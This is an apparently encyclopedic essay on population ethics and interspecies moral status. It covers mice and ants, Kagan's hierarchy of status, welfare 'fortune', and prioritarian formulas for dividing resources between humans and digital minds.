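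A human eats about 1.8 kilograms of food a day and a mouse about 3 grams, so one person's food would feed 600 mice. Even if the human enjoyed her food a hundred times as much as each mouse did, the mice together would get six times as much pleasure from it. O'Brien thinks a hundred is too generous to the human. The research organisation Rethink Priorities had estimated that pigs have slightly over half the welfare range of humans, and chickens a third. On this basis, he assumes that the welfare range of mice at a given moment is a quarter that of humans. If a mouse gets a quarter as much welfare as a human from each day, 600 mice get 150 times as much as one human from the same food.

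A mouse lives for about two years and a human for about eighty, so a mouse's whole life would contain only 1/160 as much welfare as a human's. The average life in a world of mice would therefore contain much less welfare, but the shorter lifespan doesn't make mice less efficient at turning food into welfare, because a shorter life also uses less food. The food for one human lifetime would feed 600 mice at a time for forty generations. Those 24,000 mouse lives would together contain as much welfare as 150 human lives.

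These figures are rough. A welfare range covers how bad a life can get as well as how good, so a quarter of the range need not mean a quarter of the happiness. The calculation also counts only food, and mice need shelter and care. Still, the errors would have to reach a combined factor of 150 before the resources did more good for the human.

The engineer would therefore fill the world with contented captive mice and keep only enough humans to look after them, or none if machines could do the work. There would be no elephants or chimpanzees, because they eat too much for the welfare they gain. A utilitarian who cared only about beings that exist anyway would reach a very different result. A thousand mice need 3 kilograms of food a day, which is less than two people eat, and once the mice are full and comfortable, the remaining resources can go to humans.

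Defenders of the total view have often said that nobody will have to act on the repugnant conclusion. Michael Huemer argues that crowding in as many people as possible would probably lower total welfare, and Torbjörn Tännsjö points out that the enormous population is only imaginary. O'Brien thinks that neither reply works for mice. Farmers raised between 250 and 600 billion crustaceans in 2017, and controlling how mice breed is both easier and less objectionable than controlling how people do. Because those farms exist to produce cheap food, they are weaker evidence that the animals could be happy than that such numbers are possible. A world of mice would also need far more support than it is ever likely to get. But a committed utilitarian could start a colony on her own, and O'Brien finds it implausible that she ought to.

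All this assumes that welfare consists of pleasure, and that no human pleasures are of a far more valuable kind. John Stuart Mill thought that some are, and Parfit wrote of "the best things in life". If philosophy and great music contribute vastly more to welfare than eating and play, humans might be the most efficient species. O'Brien notes that the difference need not be infinite, as long as it exceeds the advantage that mice get from being small, which for food is a factor of 600. The engineer would then fill the world with people, give up raising animals for food and pave over the wilderness.

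O'Brien finds the human world more appealing in some ways, but it has no more room for wild animals than the mouse world. A different theory of welfare favors a different species, but one species still gets nearly everything. He takes this as a reason to doubt that total welfare is all that makes one population better than another. He assumes the higher value of human pleasures for the sake of argument, and nobody has shown that a day that includes listening to Mozart contains 600 times as much welfare as a mouse's good day. He adds that digital mice might be more efficient than either humans or living mice.

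### Ants

*The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo, 2023) extends the argument to insects. An ant presumably has much less capacity for pleasure than a human, but a large enough population of ants could have more total pleasure than a human population. If we had to choose which population to create, and other things were equal, utilitarianism would imply that we should create the ants. Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept this in theory.

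Sebo sees several ways to avoid this conclusion in practice, none of them secure. We know how to give good lives to people but not to ants. Many small animals have huge numbers of offspring that mostly die young, so more of them might mean more misery, and a utilitarian would then want fewer. It may also be best to look after humans for now, because only a surviving humanity could one day look after everyone else. Sebo points out that this replaces one surprising conclusion with another, since people would come first largely as a means to the welfare of beings very unlike them.

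The insects already alive may be enough to raise the problem. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025), Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong start from the principle that the moral concern we owe a being is proportional to its capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain. They then assume, not unreasonably in their view, that many insects have at least a millionth of an average human's capacity. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, so if this holds for all of them, together they warrant at least as much moral concern as 10¹³ humans, more than a thousand times the number alive. The prior-existence view does not avoid the problem, because these insects already exist.

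Even if a group's interests add up to a large total, the next sack of grain may do more good elsewhere. As long as nobody knows how to use grain to make ants happier, a utilitarian should keep giving it to people.

### Accepting the conclusion

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong do not say whether we should accept such results or reject the principles that lead to them. Sebo would accept them. He thinks we should expect some true conclusions to seem absurd to us, because we favour ourselves, our species and the way things are, and we struggle to grasp the difference between large numbers. A population of beings like us would look like a repugnant crowd to a few much larger beings, and like a group of utility monsters to a great many smaller ones. These are good reasons to distrust our first reaction to the ants. But bias towards our own species can't explain why so many people also reject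 Parfit's original conclusion, in which both populations are human.

Defenders can also reply that every theory has this trouble. Spears (2018) proves that all the leading theories of how to rank populations, including those based on average welfare, imply a "very repugnant conclusion", a harsher version of Parfit's in which the supposedly better population also contains lives full of suffering. If so, a repugnant implication can't decide between the theories. O'Brien's argument leaves some room for an answer, because theories with equally odd implications for imaginary populations may still differ in what they require in practice, and only some may require us to breed mice. Spears's result also concerns populations that differ in size or membership, so it doesn't help a utilitarian who has 100 sacks of grain and two hungry recipients. Anyone who favors dividing the sacks equally avoids the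 implication that one recipient should get them all.

Utilitarians who can't accept these conclusions could give up the claim that people must bring about the best outcome, or the claim that the outcome with the most total welfare is the best. Sebo would rather keep both, but a unitarian can drop either. Kagan would give up unitarianism instead.

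## Kagan's hierarchy: status that comes in degrees

Kagan begins his case against unitarianism by arguing that the features that give a being moral standing come in degrees, so some beings have more of them than others, or have them in more developed forms. Unless something special prevents it, he argues, we should expect a being with more of these features to count for more. It follows that people count for more than dogs, and dogs for more than fish. In the 2018 essay that outlines his book *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), Kagan finds this argument "rather compelling", if abstract.

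The first thought is hard to deny, but the second is only a presumption, and Kagan deliberately words it as one. Someone who believes in a threshold can accept the presumption and still explain why status levels off, as Carter does when he says that respect means not grading one another. A unitarian can reply that Kagan has not yet shown that each unit of a richer mind's welfare should count for more. Fischer (2019), in *Shelly Kagan. How to Count Animals, More or Less*, adds that if the relevant features come in degrees, perhaps a being needs very little of them to have full status. Kagan therefore needs other arguments, most of which concern particular cases.

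### Feeling and acting

Kagan thinks that either sentience or agency is enough for moral standing. He defines sentience narrowly, as the ability to feel pleasure and pain, and agency as having preferences and acting on them. Ouyang (2024) explains in *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism* that sentience matters because a sentient being can be better or worse off, and agency matters because an agent has a will that merits respect. A creature that saw the colour blue, but felt nothing about it and wanted nothing, would have neither capacity.

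On Kagan's view, an agent can have moral status without feeling anything. He thinks we would wrong HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, by switching it off for ever, even if it was never conscious. He can say this because he defines desires by behaviour, so that to want something is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that tend to bring it about if one's beliefs are true. Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020), in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, object that a thermostat would then want the room to be warm, as Daniel Dennett has argued, and that moss would want to be in the shade. Kagan told them that one could require more complex representations, and more varied responses to circumstances, than a thermostat has. They are not convinced that anyone can draw this line in a principled way. This is awkward for Kagan's theory, which is built on gradual differences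 but still needs a sharp line at the bottom of the scale, because he denies that plants have any standing.

The same two capacities determine how high a being's status is. Humans can have deeper relationships and more valuable knowledge than mice, and they are more developed agents. Species membership matters only as a guide to these capacities. Kagan imagines a golden retriever that takes a miraculous vitamin and starts discussing its plans for next summer. The dog would be a person, which for Kagan means an advanced agent, and would have the same status as we do. He also thinks that capacities a being might develop, or could have had, raise its status somewhat, which matters mainly for infants and severely disabled humans.

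### Expensive cheese for mice

Unitarians say we should save a woman rather than a mouse because she has more to lose. Kagan's main argument against them is that if people's lives contain so much more welfare than the lives of mice, then mice are very badly off compared with us, and most theories of distribution favour the badly off.

Kagan begins with an imaginary society in which men are extremely well off and women extremely badly off. Most people would find this troubling, and not just because total welfare is lower than it could be. Many of us would rather benefit the women than give the men a slightly larger benefit. Crummett (2021), in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, sets out the four principles Kagan considers as explanations: equality, priority for the worse off, sufficiency, and desert. Sufficientarians want to bring everyone up to an adequate level of welfare, and see no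 pressing need to help people who have reached it. On the desert view, welfare should match what people deserve, and the women deserve as much as the men.

Suppose that mice have the same moral status as people. Even a mouse with a good life has far less welfare than most people, so an egalitarian should find the gap appalling. A prioritarian should think that the same benefit does much more good if it goes to a mouse than if it goes to almost any human. The mouse is also far below the level we would call adequate for a person. And since it has done nothing wrong, it presumably deserves as much as an ordinary person but gets much less.

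Whichever principle we prefer, we seem to have a strong reason to move resources from people to mice. Kagan concedes that we may not be able to do much for mice, but we could leave out expensive cheeses for them, seeds for birds and carrots for rabbits. He calls the idea that we must do this "an absurd conclusion". If distribution matters and equal status leads to that conclusion, mice must have a lower status than people.

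Kagan also says he cannot take seriously the idea that it is bad in itself for mice to be worse off than we are, a claim that doesn't depend on how much mice like cheese. Critics have disputed both his claim about what unitarians would have to do and his confidence that doing it would be absurd.

A unitarian might try to avoid this conclusion by saying that animals have no claims about distribution. Kagan finds it hard to see why distribution should matter a great deal among people but not at all when the badly off are animals. A unitarian might instead compare people only with other people, and mice only with other mice. Kagan rejects this too, because he sees no clear reason for the restriction.

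Utilitarians can ignore this argument, since they care only about total welfare. Kagan offers them a simpler case in which a person and an animal both need help and have the same amount of welfare at stake. He is inclined to say that it would be better to help the person. This seems to conflict with Singer's principle of equal consideration, but that principle covers only *like* interests. If it matters whose pain it is, a person's pain and a mouse's equally intense pain are not alike in every relevant way. In *Hierarchy and the Value of Outcomes*, the chapter of his book on this question, Kagan therefore argues that anyone who appeals to Singer's principle against him begs the question.

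This shows only that hierarchy is consistent with a principle most people accept. To show that hierarchy is true, Kagan relies on his readers to share his judgement about the case, and some don't. Sebo, for example, in his 2021 review *How to Count Animals, more or less, by Shelly Kagan*, would give the person's welfare no extra weight.

### The four principles adjusted for status

Kagan wants animals to have claims about distribution, but weaker ones than people have, so he makes each distributive principle sensitive to status. He doesn't say what status a mouse has, but suppose it is 0.1 and a person's is 1. Suppose also that, on a single welfare scale, a comfortable person is at 60, an ordinary mouse is at 6 and a neglected mouse is at 3.

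Sufficiency is the simplest case. Kagan thinks a person has an adequate life roughly when her basic needs are reasonably met, and that the standard for adequacy depends on a being's psychological capacities. If an adequate human life has a welfare level of 50, and the baseline falls in proportion to status, an adequate life for a mouse has a level of 5. Desert works similarly. Perhaps people deserve more welfare simply because they are people, so someone who has done nothing remarkable deserves 60 and a mouse deserves 6.

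To adjust equality, we can divide each being's welfare by its status before comparing the results. The person stays at 60, and the ordinary mouse, with a welfare of 6 and a status of 0.1, also comes out at 60. Prioritarians can use the same relative levels to decide who is badly off. Suppose they weight each unit of benefit by 100 minus the recipient's level, so a unit for the comfortable person counts for 40.

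| Principle | What it measures | Ordinary mouse with a person's status | Ordinary mouse with status 0.1 | Neglected mouse with status 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Shortfall from an adequate life | 44 | 0 | 2 |
| Desert | Shortfall from what it deserves | 54 | 0 | 3 |
| Equality | Gap between it and the person | 54 | 0 | 30 |
| Priority | Weight of one unit of benefit | 94 | 40 | 70 |

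The adjustments remove the ordinary mouse's complaint, but the neglected mouse still has one. Under equality, it has a gap of 30 in relative terms, which 3 units of welfare would close. Equalising relative levels also means dividing welfare in proportion to status. With 110 units to share, the person would get 100 and the mouse 10, instead of 55 each.

The ordinary mouse is exactly level with the person only because its status and welfare are both a tenth of hers. With a status of 0.2, it would have a relative level of 30 and a serious complaint against us. With a status of 0.05, its relative level would be 120, and an egalitarian would have to say that mice are unfairly better off than people. So the present gap is acceptable only if the status of mice is lower than that of people in about the same proportion as their welfare.

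### Weighing a benefit and judging who is badly off

Kagan uses status in another way that is easy to confuse with this one. He suggests *multiplying* a being's welfare by its status to find how much that welfare adds to the value of an outcome, so a unit of welfare for the mouse counts a tenth as much as a unit for the person. Rethink Priorities, in *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, calls the product "status-adjusted welfare" and recommends it as a common currency. Unitarians can use it too, by giving everyone the same status.

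Michaelson, in *Shelly Kagan, How to Count Animals More or Less*, applies this to medical research. Suppose that testing a vaccine on mice would make them lose 500 units of welfare and spare people a loss of 100. A unitarian utilitarian would have to reject the trial. If mice have a status of 0.1, their loss counts for only 50, and the trial is worthwhile. It would still be wrong if the mice lost 2,000 units.

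But status-adjusted welfare is the wrong measure of who is badly off. Multiplying the ordinary mouse's 6 units by 0.1 gives 0.6, which makes it look even worse off. An egalitarian who equalised status-adjusted welfare would have to raise the mouse to 600 units, ten times the level of a comfortable person. To judge whether the mouse is badly off for a being of its status, we have to divide its welfare by its status, or compare it with a lower baseline.

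The opposite mistake is to divide the benefit by status. One unit of welfare raises the mouse's relative level by 10 and the person's by only 1, so anyone who simply added up relative levels would favour mice by ten to one. Prioritarians can fall into this without noticing. Let *w* be a being's welfare and *s* its status, and let *g* be a function that rises more and more slowly, as prioritarians want. If we add up *g*(*w*/*s*) for everyone, the value of one more unit of welfare is

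*g*′(*w*/*s*)/*s*,

which is larger when status is lower, for beings at the same relative level. A prioritarian who wants low status to reduce the value of a benefit should weight each unit by *s* × *g*′(*w*/*s*) instead. Kagan himself raises problems for the status-sensitive priority view and leaves the details open.

The table below shows how much one unit of benefit counts, on the same prioritarian scale as before, with neither adjustment, either one alone, or both.

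| Recipient | Neither | Benefit multiplied by status | Level relative to status | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person at 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Ordinary mouse at 6 | 94 | 9.4 | 40 | 4 |
| Neglected mouse at 3 | 97 | 9.7 | 70 | 7 |

If we only judge the mice relative to their status, the neglected mouse comes before the comfortable person. If we also multiply the benefit by status, the person comes first unless the mouse would gain nearly six times as much. Kagan accepts both kinds of adjustment.

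Neither guarantees that people will get resources that animals could turn into much more welfare. In O'Brien's comparison, the food that keeps one human alive produces 150 times as much welfare if it goes to mice. Giving the mice a status of 0.1 reduces this to 15 times, so a rule that maximised status-adjusted welfare would still give them the food. The human would get it only if the mice had a status below 1/150.

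### Weaker rights

So far status has affected only how good an outcome is. Kagan argues that people who believe in rights against being harmed should accept hierarchy too. His example is Tom, who is stranded on a desert island and will starve unless he kills an animal.

If animals had the same rights as people, Tom would probably have to starve. An absolutist thinks it is always wrong to violate a right to life. A moderate thinks it is permissible when enough is at stake, but the threshold for killing an innocent person is high, perhaps a thousand lives, and Tom would save only one. Elmore (2022) writes in *Review of How to Count Animals, more or less* that a unitarian who believes in such rights could not let a castaway kill even a fish to save himself.

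One response is to give rights only to people and simply promote the welfare of animals. Robert Nozick summed this up as "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Kagan thinks there is no good reason for this restriction, because the capacities that plausibly ground rights, such as agency and autonomy, come in degrees, and many animals have them to some extent. He concludes that animals have rights too, but that the threshold for overriding a being's rights is lower when its status is lower.

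Michaelson points out that a deer would probably lose much more time by dying than its meat would give Tom. Suppose the deer loses five years, each containing a fifth as much welfare as a human year, and that eating it keeps Tom alive for two months. The deer then loses as much welfare as a human has in a year, six times what Tom gains. With a status of 0.1, its loss counts for a tenth of a human year. Tom's gain of a sixth is larger, but less than twice as large. If the deer's right to life had the same threshold as a person's, Tom could not kill it, so Kagan needs a lower threshold as well as a discount on the deer's welfare.

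The right to defence varies in the same way. In another of Kagan's cases, a teenage boy is about to set fire to a cat for fun. A bystander may harm the boy to stop him, though presumably not as severely as she could if the victim were a child.

### Beings above us

Kagan's two opening thoughts allow status to rise above the human level. Unlike Buchanan, who thinks personhood is the highest status, Kagan accepts that there could be superior beings who would count for more than we do. He says this may be humbling but shouldn't really bother us. He adds that such beings would still have strong duties towards us, and he rejects the suggestion that they might be entitled to enslave us.

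The adjusted principles make this harder to accept. Imagine a being with a status of 10. If the sufficiency baseline rises in proportion to status, an adequate life for this being requires a welfare level of 500. Suppose its welfare is 300, five times that of a comfortable person. Adjusted for status, its welfare is 30, the same as the neglected mouse's, and all four principles would give it a claim to more. A prioritarian who makes both adjustments would count one unit of benefit to this being as 700, compared with 40 for the person. By the reasoning that lets Tom eat the deer, a starving castaway with a status of 10 might be allowed to eat Tom.

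Kagan could answer that we have strong duties to deer as well, and that the superior being could not treat Tom however it liked. But philosophers among the superior beings could repeat his argument from distribution. They would observe that humans are much worse off than they are, find it absurd to spend their resources on closing the gap, and conclude that humans have a lower status. Anyone who accepts this reasoning about mice should be prepared to accept it about humans.

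### How people treat animals now

Kagan thinks animals count for less than people do, but for far more than we ordinarily acknowledge. He calls our treatment of them "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions", though he could easily be misread as defending it, since most people already think that animals count for less. Brouwer and van der Deijl report that he expects a fully developed version of his theory to require us, at the very least, to become vegetarians and stop hunting for pleasure.

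The arithmetic supports Kagan if the discount is moderate. If animals have a status of 0.1, a practice that harms them makes the outcome better only if people gain more than a tenth as much welfare as the animals lose, and even then it may violate the animals' rights. Kagan also thinks hierarchy could help animals politically. He suspects many efforts to secure decent treatment for them will fail until more philosophers recognise hierarchy. Elmore suggests that people may listen more readily to a view that fits common sense.

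Kagan admits that his book doesn't contain the arguments for his condemnation of how we treat animals, because they would need a more detailed theory than anyone yet has. Fischer points out that the book leaves open that status might fall very steeply just below the human level, in which case we could go on treating animals more or less as we do now. Kagan doesn't believe that it falls so steeply, but he gives no argument against the possibility. Defending current farming in this way would require assigning animals a very low status. If animals lose a hundred times as much welfare from farming as people gain, their status would have to be below 0.01 for the gain to outweigh the loss.

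## Priority to the worse off when capacities for welfare differ

Kagan avoids having to transfer people's resources to mice by giving mice a lower moral status. Another way is to leave everyone's status equal and reconsider what it means to be badly off. A contented mouse has little welfare compared with us, but it may have nearly as much as any mouse could have, so it does not seem badly off.

### Nine out of ten and ten out of a hundred

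Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* gives the example of a mouse with a welfare of 9 out of a possible 10 and a human with a welfare of 10 out of a possible 100. In absolute terms the mouse is slightly worse off, so a prioritarian or an egalitarian would give it one more unit of welfare before giving the human one. The extra unit would then go to an animal that is almost as happy as a mouse can be, ahead of a human whose life is going very badly for a human.

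The mouse gets priority only if the benefits are about equal. Suppose a prioritarian measures the moral value of each life by the natural logarithm of its welfare. Raising the mouse from 9 to 10 adds 0.105 and raising the human from 10 to 11 adds 0.095, so helping the mouse does slightly more good. But raising the human by two units would add 0.182, and raising her to 100 would add 2.3, about 22 times as much as the mouse's one unit. Crummett adds that if our minds let us flourish more than mice, they presumably let us suffer more too. The worst-off humans would then be worse off than the worst-off mice even in absolute terms.

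This makes absolute priority less alarming in practice. But the happy mouse still comes before the unhappy human when each would gain one unit, and many people will think the human should come first.

### Fortune

Kagan finds it absurd that equality would require large transfers from people to animals, a result that Peter Vallentyne had already called the "Problematic Conclusion" in "Of Mice and Men" (2005). Vallentyne suggests equalising "fortune", which is a being's welfare relative to its capacity for welfare, rather than welfare itself. In his example, quoted in Morreale's *Distributive Justice and Animal Welfare* (2021), a mouse has a welfare of 1 out of a possible 2, and a human has 100 out of a possible 200. Both have a fortune of 0.5, so an egalitarian can leave them as they are. Some resources would still move between the species, because some mice do badly for mice and some humans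 do badly for humans.

Measuring fortune therefore helps with the case of contented mice but doesn't justify neglecting farmed hens. In *If you’re an egalitarian, how come you’re a speciesist?*, a post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre, Catia Faria points to more than 60 billion land animals in the food industry, which have almost no source of enjoyment before they die painfully. Such animals are badly off on either measure.

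Simply adding up fortunes would favour mice, as would adding up Kagan's relative levels. It is safer to use fortune to decide who is badly off, but still measure benefits in welfare.

### Whose ceiling?

It is hard to say what a being's capacity for welfare is. In *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, McMahan separates fortune from welfare much as Vallentyne does. A contented dog is flourishing, but a human adult with no more welfare than the dog would be in a terrible state. Most of us don't think that being a cat is a misfortune, though McMahan mentions a story that the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart let his cat keep his favourite armchair because he pitied it for being a cat.

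The obvious standard is what is normal for the species. McMahan objects by imagining a chimpanzee that genetic engineers have given the mind of a ten-year-old child. After some years it suffers brain damage and then lives contentedly as an ordinary chimpanzee. By the standard of its species it is doing fine, yet it seems to have suffered a terrible loss. He then imagines many of these enhanced chimpanzees breeding until they outnumber the ordinary ones. The ordinary chimpanzees would now fall far below the norm and count as unfortunate, although nothing in their own lives had changed. Vallentyne raises a similar doubt when he asks why morality should be more concerned with a human born with only the potential of a mouse than with a mouse.

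We could instead compare a being's capacities with the best it might have been born with. But different genes might have produced a different individual. Of two people with the same impairment, the one impaired by an accident could then count as unfortunate while the one impaired by their genes does not. And if genetic engineers could have made all of us cleverer, we would all count as unfortunate.

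McMahan next imagines that a stroke reduces Bertrand Russell to the welfare of a contented dog. Russell's state is dreadful because he used to be capable of much more, which suggests measuring a being's welfare against the highest capacities it has ever had. This fails for an infant whose brain damage stops it developing, since the infant never had higher capacities. McMahan therefore also counts capacities that a being had the native potential to develop. He thinks this account is better than its rivals but admits that it has problems. For instance, it implies that Russell and the infant are equally unfortunate if the infant could have become as capable as Russell was, but losing a developed mind seems worse than losing the chance to develop one.

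The most serious problem is deciding where native potential ends. If a drug supplies a chemical that someone's brain lacks, we say it awakens abilities she already had. Grafting new tissue into her brain seems different, but McMahan can't find a principled line between the two. If the graft also counted as realising her potential, any animal whose brain we could enlarge would be unfortunate until we did.

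On McMahan's account, people born with very severe cognitive impairments need not be badly off, because they never had the potential for more. He accepts this and concludes that nobody owes them special compensation on the ground that they are badly off. Grau's *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation* argues that McMahan's later version of the account already allows some comparison with others, so it should allow comparison with the rest of one's species. That would fit common sense about human disability better, but it might bring back the problem about chimpanzees.

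Ceilings that someone can change create even greater difficulties. A farmer could improve his hens' fortune by breeding hens with a lower capacity for welfare, without making any hen happier. A company could likewise reduce a digital mind's claims by building it with a low ceiling. If a routine upgrade would raise that ceiling a thousandfold, it is unclear whether the mind is flourishing now or terribly deprived.

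### A threshold that postpones the problem

Faria rejects fortune because of what it implies about people with cognitive disabilities. Under it, if two people are in equal distress and one has a much lower capacity for welfare, the one with the higher capacity has the stronger claim because they fall further short of it. Faria thinks this is especially hard to accept when people are suffering, since someone with little welfare should have a more pressing claim to help.

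The same problem arises among ordinary adults, whose capacities also differ. Vallentyne could avoid it by treating everyone above some threshold as having the same capacity, and moral agency is the natural threshold. But Faria points out that the capacities behind moral agency also come in degrees, so a threshold there "merely postpones" the problem. Carter's argument that we should not grade one another as agents might answer her objection for persons, because it gives a reason to ignore differences among agents. But it doesn't justify giving a weaker claim to beings who are not agents.

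Faria would accept the transfer to animals that Vallentyne wanted to avoid. She says egalitarianism demands so much of us only because the world is so far from what it should be. Ingmar Persson had already argued, in *A Basis for (Interspecies) Equality*, that the considerations that justify equality among humans might also justify it between humans and other species. McMahan disagrees. He thinks justice applies only among beings with certain psychological capacities, and that we owe animals consideration as a matter of beneficence.

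Faria compares an egalitarian who leaves animals out to a utilitarian who maximises welfare only on Wednesdays. The comparison is unfair to people who care about equality because they live under shared institutions, since their reason for the restriction has nothing to do with species. Her better reply to them is that animals already bear some of the burdens of those institutions. Dairy cows, for example, are part of the economy, although they never agreed to join it.

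### Moments and lifetimes

How badly off an animal is also depends on the period we look at. If a dog lives for 15 years and a human for 75, and they are equally happy in each year, the dog has a fifth as much welfare over its lifetime. The dog comes first if we give priority to those with the worst lives as a whole, but the two have equal claims if we give priority to those who are worst off at a given moment. Nils Holtug discussed both versions of priority in a 2007 essay on equality for animals.

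Morreale illustrates the choice with two ways of distributing 50 units of welfare over four periods, of which the dog lives through only one.

| | Human in each period | Dog in its one period | Human's total | Dog's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 10 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Second distribution | 6.25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Whole-life priority favours the second distribution, but moment-by-moment priority does not, though Morreale mistakenly says it does. If we value each period by the square root of its welfare, the first distribution scores 15.8 and the second 15, because the dog's extra welfare comes when the dog is already very well off.

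Looking at welfare moment by moment therefore removes the part of the Problematic Conclusion that comes from animals' short lives, but it doesn't help with animals that have less welfare than we do at every moment. Another difficulty, which Holtug saw, is that it would give someone who is miserable today, but happy on every other day of her life, priority over someone who is nearly as miserable every day.

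### A large benefit for a bee

A recipient's capacity for welfare might affect the size of a benefit as well as how badly off the recipient is. Most people would save one human life rather than cure any number of mild headaches, and a natural explanation is that curing a headache is too small a benefit to count against saving a life. Lohmar (2025) points out in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species* that if a bee's capacity for welfare is tiny compared with ours, this explanation would also make every benefit to a bee irrelevant, including saving its life.

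Lohmar tests the idea by putting humans in the position of the bee. He imagines a being that could gain a million times as much welfare as any human, and a choice between helping this being and helping a billion humans. Helping the humans would do a thousand times as much good in total. But each human's benefit is tiny compared with the being's, so this explanation implies that we should help the being. Lohmar thinks this is clearly wrong. He concludes that a benefit can be important because it is large for the one who gets it, even if it is small on an absolute scale.

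A purely relative measure also fails. Suppose that curing a human headache produces as much welfare as saving a bee's life. The headache is trivial relative to a human's capacity for welfare, while the bee's life is everything the bee has, so we would have to save one bee rather than spare all of humanity a headache. Lohmar therefore proposes that a benefit is relevant if it is large enough on *either* measure. Enough headaches can then outweigh a bee's life. Enough bees' lives could in principle outweigh a human life, but no number of ordinary headaches can.

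This principle determines which benefits can compete with one another, but not how much each being should get. It still suggests that neither measure is enough by itself.

### How strong does priority have to be?

On either measure, the division of resources depends on how much more a benefit to the worse off matters. We can calculate how a prioritarian would divide the 1,000 units of energy between the human and the digital mind in the first section's example, where the digital mind gets 1,000 times as much welfare from each unit.

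Let *e* be a being's resource efficiency and *r* its share, so that its welfare is *e*·*r*. Let *s* be its status. The strength of priority is η (the Greek letter eta), and a unit of welfare for someone who already has a welfare of *x* counts for *x*^(−η). If η is 0, there is no priority at all. If η is 1, a benefit counts half as much when it goes to someone with twice the welfare, and if η is 2, it counts a quarter as much. The prioritarian maximises the sum over everyone of

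*s*·*g*(*e*·*r*), where *g*′(*x*) = *x*^(−η).

At the best division, one more unit of energy would add the same value whoever received it. Otherwise, moving some energy would be an improvement. A unit of energy gives a being *e* units of welfare, each of which counts for *s*·(*e*·*r*)^(−η), so for every recipient

*s*·*e*·(*e*·*r*)^(−η) = λ,

where λ is the same number for everyone. Solving for *r* shows that each share is proportional to

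*s*^(1/η) · *e*^((1−η)/η).

If the human and the digital mind have equal status, the results are as follows.

| Strength of priority | Human's share | Human's welfare | Digital mind's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1/2 | 0.1% | about 1 | about 999,000 |
| η = 1 | 50% | 500 | 500,000 |
| η = 2 | 97% | about 969 | about 30,700 |

The shares are equal at η = 1 because two effects cancel. When both have the same amount of energy, the digital mind gets 1,000 times as much welfare from the next unit of energy, but it also already has 1,000 times as much welfare, so each unit of welfare it gains counts a thousandth as much. A more efficient candidate gets a larger share when η is below 1 and a smaller share when η is above 1.

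As η falls towards 0, nearly everything goes to the digital mind, as under the utilitarian rule. As η rises without limit, the division approaches equal welfare. A prioritarian could therefore end up close to any of the four divisions in the first section, and fairly small differences in η separate them. Readers can find their own η by imagining one person with twice as much welfare as another, and asking how many units for the better-off person would be as good as one unit for the worse-off person. Reasonable people could easily answer either 1.4 or 4. An answer of about 1.4 implies an η of 1/2, which gives the human 0.1 per cent, while an answer of 4 implies an η of 2, which gives her 97 per cent.

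The formula assumes that welfare is always positive, that neither being has any welfare without energy, and that each unit of energy produces the same amount of welfare. If welfare rose with the square root of energy instead, the human would get about 1 per cent of the energy at η = 1/2, and still half at η = 1.

Differences in status matter most when priority is weak. Suppose the digital mind has a tenth of the human's status. At η = 1/2, this divides the ratio of its share to hers by 100, which raises her share from 0.1 per cent to 9 per cent. At η = 1, it divides the ratio by 10 and she gets 91 per cent. At η = 2, she gets 99 per cent.

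Someone might prefer to judge how badly off each being is relative to its status, by maximising the sum of *s*·*g*(*e*·*r*/*s*). This treats a being with a status of 10 like ten people who share its welfare equally. The *s* in front cancels the *s* that divides the welfare when we work out what another unit of energy is worth, so the condition becomes

*e*·(*e*·*r*/*s*)^(−η) = λ,

and each share is proportional to *s*·*e*^((1−η)/η). Among equally efficient beings, shares are then simply proportional to status, however strong priority is. Kagan's further discount on the benefit itself would multiply each share by *s*^(1/η) as well.

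The same formula applies if we count benefits in welfare but weight them by fortune, meaning how far each being is below its ceiling *c* in proportional terms. *c* then replaces *s*, and shares are proportional to *c*·*e*^((1−η)/η). Suppose the digital mind's ceiling is 1,000 times as high as the human's. The human then gets 0.1 per cent instead of half at η = 1, and 3 per cent instead of 97 at η = 2. Even with the strongest possible priority to the worse off, she would get no more than half. So if we use fortune to avoid giving most of our resources to mice, we would have to give most of them to minds with much higher ceilings than ours.

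### Priority between groups

The formula also assumes that we know who the recipients are. In 2024 the philosopher Frank Hong argued that if we can choose who will exist, ordinary priority does not protect humans at all. He supposes that the resources for one happy human could support ten digital minds, each with 100 times her welfare. On most theories, replacing her with the ten makes the world better. Each further replacement is also an improvement, so the best world has no humans left.

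Giving priority to the worse off reduces the value of replacing each human with digital minds, but does not make it negative. If value is the square root of welfare, a human with a welfare of 1 contributes 1, while ten digital minds with a welfare of 100 contribute 10 each. Hong points out that the replacement is still better even if welfare above the human maximum adds no value, since ten beings at that maximum are better than one. Someone could object that creating a happy being is never better than not creating one, because nobody is worse off for not existing. But this implies only that a world without humans would be no better than ours, and Hong wants to say that it would be worse.

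His solution is to apply priority to groups. He adds up the welfare of all humans and the welfare of all digital minds, applies a function like *g* to each total, and maximises the sum of the two results. If digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, the square root gives humans about 0.1 per cent of the resources and the logarithm gives them 50 per cent. These are the shares in the table for η = 1/2 and η = 1, but they now go to whole groups, so they do not shrink as the digital minds multiply. Under ordinary priority at η = 1, copying digital minds would shrink the human's share just as it does under equal shares.

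Hong also defends the idea with examples that don't involve digital minds. In one, a nature reserve would allow 100 polar bears to live with 5 units of welfare each per year, while a shopping mall on the same land would give 1,000 people one extra unit each. The mall produces twice as much welfare, but many of us would choose the reserve. Hong thinks this choice can be explained by the idea that welfare matters more when it goes to a group that has less of it. But people who value polar bears for other reasons, such as their rarity or beauty, can prefer the reserve without accepting that explanation.

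Group priority can also neglect badly off individuals. A small benefit to a comfortable human might come before a large benefit to a miserable digital mind, because humans as a group have less welfare. Hong accepts such results to prevent needy digital minds from crowding humans out.

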